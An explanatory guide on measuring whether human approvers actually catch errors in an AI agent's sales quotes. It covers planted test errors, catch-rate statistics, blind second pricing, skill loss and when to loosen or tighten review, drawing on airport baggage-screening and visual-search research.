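### What the approval rate hides

If eight of the 225 quotes sent for approval in a week are wrong, an approver who catches every error accepts 217, and one who never reads the quotes accepts all 225.

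| Approver | Wrong quotes stopped, out of 8 | Sound quotes refused, out of 217 | Quotes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8 | 0 | 217 (96.4%) |
| Never reads | 0 | 0 | 225 (100%) |
| Refuses eight quotes, all of them sound | 0 | 8 | 217 (96.4%) |

The approval rates of an approver who reads perfectly and one who approves everything unread differ by less than four percentage points. An approver who refuses as many quotes as the perfect one, but gets every refusal wrong, has the same rate as the perfect one. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts airport screeners' decisions into four outcomes, depending on whether the bag held a threat and whether the screener reported one. The approval rate combines two such outcomes, the sound quotes an approver rightly accepts and the wrong ones she misses.

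The approval rate can also leave out corrections. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting it. Likewise, a manager who fixes the volume tier on every quote before approving it would have a 100% approval rate even though the agent is always wrong. The firm should therefore count corrected quotes separately and record what changed.

### Measures that reveal more

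| Measure | How to get it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Plant known errors and count how many approvers stop | Planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| False refusals | Have a second person check a sample of refused quotes | The second person may make the same mistake |
| Review time against complexity | Compare one-line renewals with long custom quotes | An open screen may have nobody reading it |
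| Value of overrides | Check corrections against the price rules, and judgement calls against later profit | Profit takes months to appear |
| Long runs of approvals | Count how many quotes each approver accepts in a row | A good agent also produces long runs |
| Errors found after sending | Trace disputes, credit notes and audit findings back to the approval | Customers seldom report that they paid too little |

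Review time is most useful for comparing how an approver handles simple and complex quotes. If she spends two minutes on a one-line renewal and two minutes on a 20-line quote with custom terms, she is probably not reading the long one. But a slow review isn't necessarily a good one, and time barely correlated with accuracy among the people who checked emissions figures.

To judge a run of approvals, the firm needs to know how often a run that long would occur by chance. An approver who rejects 60% of the wrong quotes and 4% of the correct ones rejects about 6% of all the quotes she reviews. If she reviews 75 quotes a week, she will approve at least 50 in a row about ten times a year, but at least 100 in a row only about once every two years. A run of 100 is a good reason to recheck some of those quotes, but not to reprimand her.

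How a firm can test overrides depends on how the price is set. When the price table determines the answer, the firm can look up whether the approver was right. For a discretionary discount, it can occasionally block an override at random, keep the agent's price, and compare the profits with those from overrides it allowed, much as Zalando's researchers did when they blocked managers' overrides.

Real errors that surface after sending give a skewed picture of what approvers miss. Customers have a reason to complain when they pay $18,000 too much for 300 seats, but not when they pay $12,000 too little for 200.

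### Planted targets in airports and laboratories

Airports have long experience of planting errors. Their X-ray machines can add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection. Screeners get practice at finding things they almost never see, and managers learn what share of the planted threats each screener finds. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they screen again, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

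The practice responds to a well-documented problem. Studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* suggests that this effect of rarity could account for a substantial share of the cancers that radiologists miss in breast screening. The invented firm's approvers may face a similar problem because only about 3.6% of the quotes they receive are wrong, although reading a quote isn't the same as searching an image.

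Planted targets can help people find the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. Real Ts appeared on 10% of 250 screens. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens, each with a T that the software pointed out after the student responded. With these added, students found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 76%. A further experiment suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback.

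The benefit was narrow, however. When students searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. If a firm plants only wrong volume discounts, its approvers might similarly get better at finding those but not at noticing a missing installation fee.

In other experiments, false alarms also rose when people saw targets more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one research group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated cancer screening with mostly student observers. They planted images with targets, which raised the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%, and compared this with the usual practice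 of having two people read each image. People found more targets with the planted images, but false alarms almost tripled in the experiment with more realistic tumours. The two arrangements also used different rules for second opinions, so the planted images may not explain the whole increase.

Chen and Howe suspect that planting targets works better when they are easy to tell from their background. If so, planting errors would suit volume discounts, which an approver can check against the price table, better than loyalty discounts, which she has to judge. If planting errors raised false refusals at the invented firm from 4% to 12%, approvers would turn down about 17 more sound quotes a week, at a cost of roughly $870.

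### How to plant errors in quotes

The hardest part of testing people with planted errors is making the errors realistic. When 51 airport screeners rated 600 planted threat images, they judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Screeners at that airport found 88% of planted threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more planted threats also do better in a separate certification test.

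The invented firm could plant errors as follows:

1. Collect the agent's real mistakes from refused drafts, billing disputes and random checks. Include some that approvers missed, because a set made only of caught errors will be too easy.
2. Copy a recent sound quote and introduce one mistake, keeping the same mix of errors as in real drafts. Some of them should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, found that good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes.
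3. Match the difficulty. Ask two people outside the approval team to look for each planted error and some real ones, using only the approval screen, and compare how long they take. If neither can find a planted error with plenty of time, fix the screen before blaming approvers for missing it.
4. Keep the quote from customers. Give it a marker that approvers can't see, and have the software refuse to send anything that carries the marker. Exclude it from sales forecasts, commissions and the data that pricing tools learn from.
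5. Tell approvers and salespeople that the practice exists, why the firm does it and who sees the results, but not which quotes it has planted. Chen and Howe told their observers about the planted images because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.
6. Count an error as caught only if the approver corrects it or names it. One coordinator should answer questions about planted quotes, so that an approver who asks about a missing fee gets credit for noticing.
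7. Add some unusual but valid quotes to measure false refusals. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested its automatic checks with 65 planted defects and 69 changes that contained none. Most objections to the changes without a planted defect named real weaknesses, so the firm should examine each objection before it counts it as a mistake.

Before the first live test, somebody should approve a planted quote and check that it isn't sent. Jarmak describes her own approval queue, where some scripts let actions through when a required component was missing. If the invented firm's software can't read the hidden marker, it should stop sending all quotes until someone fixes the problem.

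To compare approvers or screens, the firm also has to use the same planted errors for each. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), reviewers in an error-finding test all received the same paper with the same inserted errors. The project's automated test used different errors for different systems, so unequal difficulty may explain part of the gap between the systems' results.

### How often to plant them

Too many planted errors can change the vigilance that the firm wants to measure. Planting five a week would raise the share of wrong quotes in the queue from 8 in 225 (3.6%) to 13 in 230 (5.7%). No study cited here tests such a small increase. Becker and colleagues raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%, and Chen and Howe went much further.

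Planting errors to test approvers may change how they work. To check, the firm can plant no errors in some randomly chosen weeks and give approvers their results only once a month, so they can't tell which weeks those were. If they refuse more ordinary quotes or read more slowly in the weeks with planted errors, the planting is changing how they work. That may be welcome, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the firm keeps planting errors.

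Each week, approvers spend about 40 minutes reviewing five planted quotes, which gives the firm 60 results after 12 weeks. If they catch 45 of the 60, their measured catch rate is 75%, but their true rate may differ because of chance. The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true rate about 95 times in 100.

| Planted errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
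|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 60 | 45 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| 240 | 180 | 75% | 69% to 80% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for the catch rate takes about four times as many planted errors. Sixty planted errors are enough to show that approvers catch more than 60%, but not to tell a catch rate of 70% from one of 80%.

Real errors provide a rough check on whether the planted ones are too easy to catch. Suppose approvers stop 58 real errors in 2,700 quotes over the same 12 weeks. A careful auditor then reads 300 of the roughly 2,540 quotes they accepted and finds four more errors. That suggests approvers missed about 34 errors and caught about 63% of the real ones. But because the auditor found only four, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and that uncertainty is the main reason to plant errors.

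### What an audit without errors proves

Quotes that the software approves automatically need an audit too. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen ones and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because if 1% were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct quotes in a row would be about 5% (0.99^300). For other sample sizes with no errors, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of quotes checked.

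An error rate below 1% may still be too high. If two of the invented firm's 275 unreviewed quotes are wrong each week (about 0.7%), an audit of 300 quotes has an 11% chance of finding no errors. The 1% upper limit also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If she notices three in four, the limit rises to about 1.3%.

### Blind second pricing

In blind second pricing, a second approver prices a quote without seeing the agent's proposal or the first approver's decision. Each week the coordinator could pick ten reviewed quotes at random and give the second approver the customer's request, the costs and the price table for each. Pricing ten quotes at 12 minutes each takes two hours.

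For a price that the rules determine, any difference means somebody made a mistake. For discretionary discounts, the blind prices show how strongly the agent's proposal anchors approvers. Suppose the agent proposes an average discount of 18%, approvers who see this settle on 17%, and people who price the same quotes blind choose 14%. The approvers have moved only one percentage point from the agent's proposal, out of the four between it and the blind average. The 14% discount isn't necessarily better, but the approvers are adding less of their own judgement than someone would assume from their signatures.

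The firm also needs to know how much two people's prices for the same order differ when neither has seen another price. If those prices are typically 4% apart, a 3% gap between the agent's price and an approver's is not evidence that either made an error.

Salespeople should build some randomly chosen quotes without the agent. If they build 25 a week, the firm has 300 after 12 weeks and can compare their errors, profit and preparation time with those of the agent's quotes. Without this baseline, a sales director might blame the agent for an error rate that was just as high before the firm bought the agent. These quotes also need normal approval, because people misread price tables too.

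### Loss of skill

Building quotes by hand also keeps people in practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators in industrial control rooms lose the practice they need to step in when a machine fails, because machines have taken over the routine work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents.

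Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that associate sustained AI use with weaker critical thinking and less vigilance, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They are especially concerned about beginners, who may never develop the skills they need to judge an agent's work. They respond to the argument that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by distinguishing the two technologies. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise.

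This evidence is a weak basis for predictions about a deal desk because none of the cited findings concerns quotes. Brain connectivity during essay writing, for example, doesn't show whether a manager will forget what 200 seats should cost. Jarmak notes that applying Bainbridge's idea to software agents rests on analogy rather than measurement.

A firm can measure the effect on its own staff at little cost. Twice a year, each approver could price 20 new customer requests without the agent. Each set should be similar in kind and difficulty to the last. If the group's scores fall, the approvers should build more quotes by hand. New approvers should build quotes by hand for their first few months, before they approve any of the agent's drafts.

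### What the 2026 papers recommend

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends many of these measures for AI agents in general. Mitchell and colleagues do the same in a position paper that lists methods but does not test them. The evidence is stronger for some recommendations than for others.

| Recommendation | Source | Evidence |
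|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors and count the misses | Both | Laboratory searches and long use in airports, but no trial with approvers of quotes |
| Limit each reviewer's workload | Reid and colleagues | A simulation by Turan with no human reviewers |
| Watch review times and override rates | Both | Neither paper tests whether these predict missed errors |
| Have people decide before they see the agent's answer | Mitchell and colleagues | Experiments with mixed results |
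| Respond to missed planted errors with a break, a change of task or retraining | Mitchell and colleagues | EU airports retrain low scorers, but the studies here don't test whether this helps |
| Keep some of the work for people | Both | Neither paper reports a trial |

Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing how reviewers perform with ample time and under their normal workload. This is probably the most useful of the untested ideas for a deal desk. If approvers find 18 of 20 errors with ample time but only 10 of 20 similar ones in the normal queue, they lack time rather than skill, and more training won't help much.

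Another suggested test is to ask reviewers to reconstruct finished cases from memory. An hour after approving a quote, a manager could be asked to explain why the customer qualified for the discount and where she saw the evidence. If she remembers only that the screen showed "volume discount", she probably never checked the discount tier.

### Surveillance and gaming

Approvers may reasonably object that the firm is timing their work and setting traps for them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people are under pressure to score well on it.

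Each approver sees too few planted errors for individual scores to be reliable. If three approvers share 60 planted errors, each sees 20. One who catches 15 and one who catches 12 could easily be equally good, so a bonus or warning based on that gap would mostly reflect luck. The firm should report catch rates for the team and not use the results in pay decisions. It should also write down beforehand who may see individual results and when it will delete them.

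This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a firm needs individual results to find an approver who has stopped reading. The firm can reduce the unfairness by looking at individual results only after the team's catch rate has dropped, and by checking the approver's screen and workload before questioning her effort. Managers who approve quotes should take the same tests.

It is easier to limit how much approvers game the test. An approver can catch every planted error by refusing everything, so the firm must always check the catch rate together with false refusals. She may also learn to recognise planted quotes by an old date or an unfamiliar customer. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that airport screeners could look for odd-looking images rather than real threats. The firm should therefore retire each planted quote after one use per approver, and suspect gaming if the catch rate rises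 but just as many real errors still reach customers.

### When to loosen or tighten approval

A high approval rate doesn't justify fewer approvals. Jarmak discusses a practitioner's proposal to give an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, and finds no measurement supporting that figure. At the invented firm, the agent would meet this threshold even if the approver approved everything without reading it.

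The break-even test, which compares what a review saves with what it costs, is a better guide. Suppose a wrong discount costs the firm $600, approvers catch 75% of errors, and each review costs $12. If auditors check 300 of the agent's drafts for 10-seat orders and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, so an average review probably saves less than $4.50 (1% × 75% × $600). The firm should then stop reviewing these orders and check a random sample instead.

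The same clean audit would not justify skipping review of 200-seat quotes. With $12,000 at stake, a review could still save up to $90 on average. Review is worth its cost unless fewer than one quote in 750 is wrong. To show that, the firm would need about 2,250 drafts without an error, which would take more than two years at 20 such quotes a week. By then the vendor will probably have changed the model, and Jarmak points out that a track record applies only to the version that earned it. A firm may therefore never collect enough evidence to remove the approver where mistakes are rare and expensive.

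| What the firm finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The likely upper limit on errors in one class of quote makes review cost more than it saves | Stop routine approval for that class and keep random checks |
| Approvers catch fewer errors, and long quotes get no more time than short ones | Narrow the triggers or add review hours |
| The catch rate stays low after the workload falls | Check whether the screen shows the facts that reveal the error |
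| One approver misses errors that colleagues catch on the same screen and with the same workload | Retrain and retest her, then change the approver if nothing improves |
| The agent makes more errors, or repeats one kind | Remove the power involved, such as proposing discounts that aren't in the price table |
| The vendor changes the model, or the firm changes its instructions | Return the affected quotes to review until a new audit is complete |
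| A quote reaches a customer without the approval it needed | Stop the agent from sending quotes until someone has closed the gap |

A firm should require less evidence to tighten oversight than to loosen it. If approvers caught 30 of 60 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 62%, so their true catch rate could still meet a 60% target. The firm should cut their workload straight away anyway, because it can easily reverse that decision if later results are better, but can't as easily recover the money lost on a month of underpriced contracts.

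### Withdrawing a wrong quote

Some wrong quotes will get through whatever the catch rate. If the $93,600 quote for 200 seats has gone out, the deal desk should work through these steps the same day:

1. Disable the customer's acceptance link and pause any software that turns accepted quotes into orders.
2. Find out whether the customer has accepted. In many legal systems a seller can withdraw an offer before that, but a promise to keep the offer open until a certain date may bind it.
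3. If the customer hasn't accepted, have the salesperson phone and then send a written withdrawal that names the old quote, explains the mistake and attaches the correct one at $105,600.
4. If the customer has accepted, ask a lawyer before demanding more money. Honouring the price may cost less than a dispute over $12,000.
5. If the mistake overcharged the customer, correct it without waiting for a complaint.
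6. Search for the same error in other quotes from the same version of the agent, starting with those that customers haven't yet accepted.
7. Save what the approver saw and how long she had, then add the mistake to the set of errors for planting.
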